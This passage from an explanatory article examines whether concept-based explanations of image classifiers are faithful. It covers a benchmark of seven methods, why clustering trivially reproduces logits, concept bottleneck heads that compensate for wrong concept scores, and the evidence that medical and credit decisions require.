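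They then tested seven methods on a network that recognises objects, with five concepts per class. The error ranged from 0.20 for a sparse autoencoder to 0.93. One method, ICE, chose the same class as the network for 98.9% of the images but had an error of 0.63. Its explanations usually led to the network's answer without reproducing how the network divided probability among the classes.

These results apply to the last layer, where a weighted sum can describe the network's calculation exactly. Kumar and Ahuja note that their measure does not cover earlier layers. Some of the methods were also designed to reconstruct the features rather than predict the logits directly, so a high error comes partly from requiring the calculation to be simple.

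Reproducing the output is not enough to make the concepts meaningful. Suppose a head averages the vectors of *N* regions and applies the weights **w**, and a researcher clusters the regions of a single image. If cluster *k* contains *n*ₖ regions, then

**w** · (average of all vectors) = Σₖ (*n*ₖ/*N*) **w** · **μ**ₖ.

The clusters reproduce the logit exactly, apart from any constant the head adds, because each centroid is the average of its members. Any grouping would do the same, even a random one, so reproducing the logit is informative only when the centroids come from other images, as the concepts do in Kumar and Ahuja's benchmark.

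Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026), in *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, found a similar problem in models that convert an encoder's features into concept scores and train a new head on those scores. They call the scores faithful if they match the concepts actually present in the image. A head trained on random scores could be nearly as accurate as one trained on scores for named concepts, because enough random combinations of the features preserve the features' information.

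They also used artificial images whose shapes, colours and textures were known. When they learned the concepts from images that looked different from the task's images, the concept scores were right 77% of the time on the task's images. A newly trained head still classified every image correctly, but a head that applied the correct rule for combining the concepts was right only 21% of the time. The trained head had compensated for the wrong concept scores, so its accuracy hid those errors.

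The same can happen in the retinal example. A new head could diagnose disease accurately from cluster assignments even if the cluster a researcher has named "bleed" does not contain bleeds, so an expert would have to inspect the cluster's members to check.

The purpose of an explanation determines which evidence it needs. Shanklin and colleagues discuss US lenders, which must give the main reasons for refusing credit and base those reasons on factors they actually considered. A map showing that an encoder separates an applicant's income from their debts would not meet this requirement, but it could help a developer check whether the encoder has preserved both kinds of information.

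A doctor asking why a network diagnosed disease needs the same kind of evidence as the refused applicant. *ConceptSMILE* (2026) provides part of this evidence. It masks the evidence for a lesion or a blood vessel and measures how the response for that concept changes. A segmentation model gave more faithful explanations for lesions in several datasets, while a vision-language model was particularly consistent for vessels. These tests connect a region to a concept, but the doctor would still need to change the concept's response and see whether the diagnosis changes.
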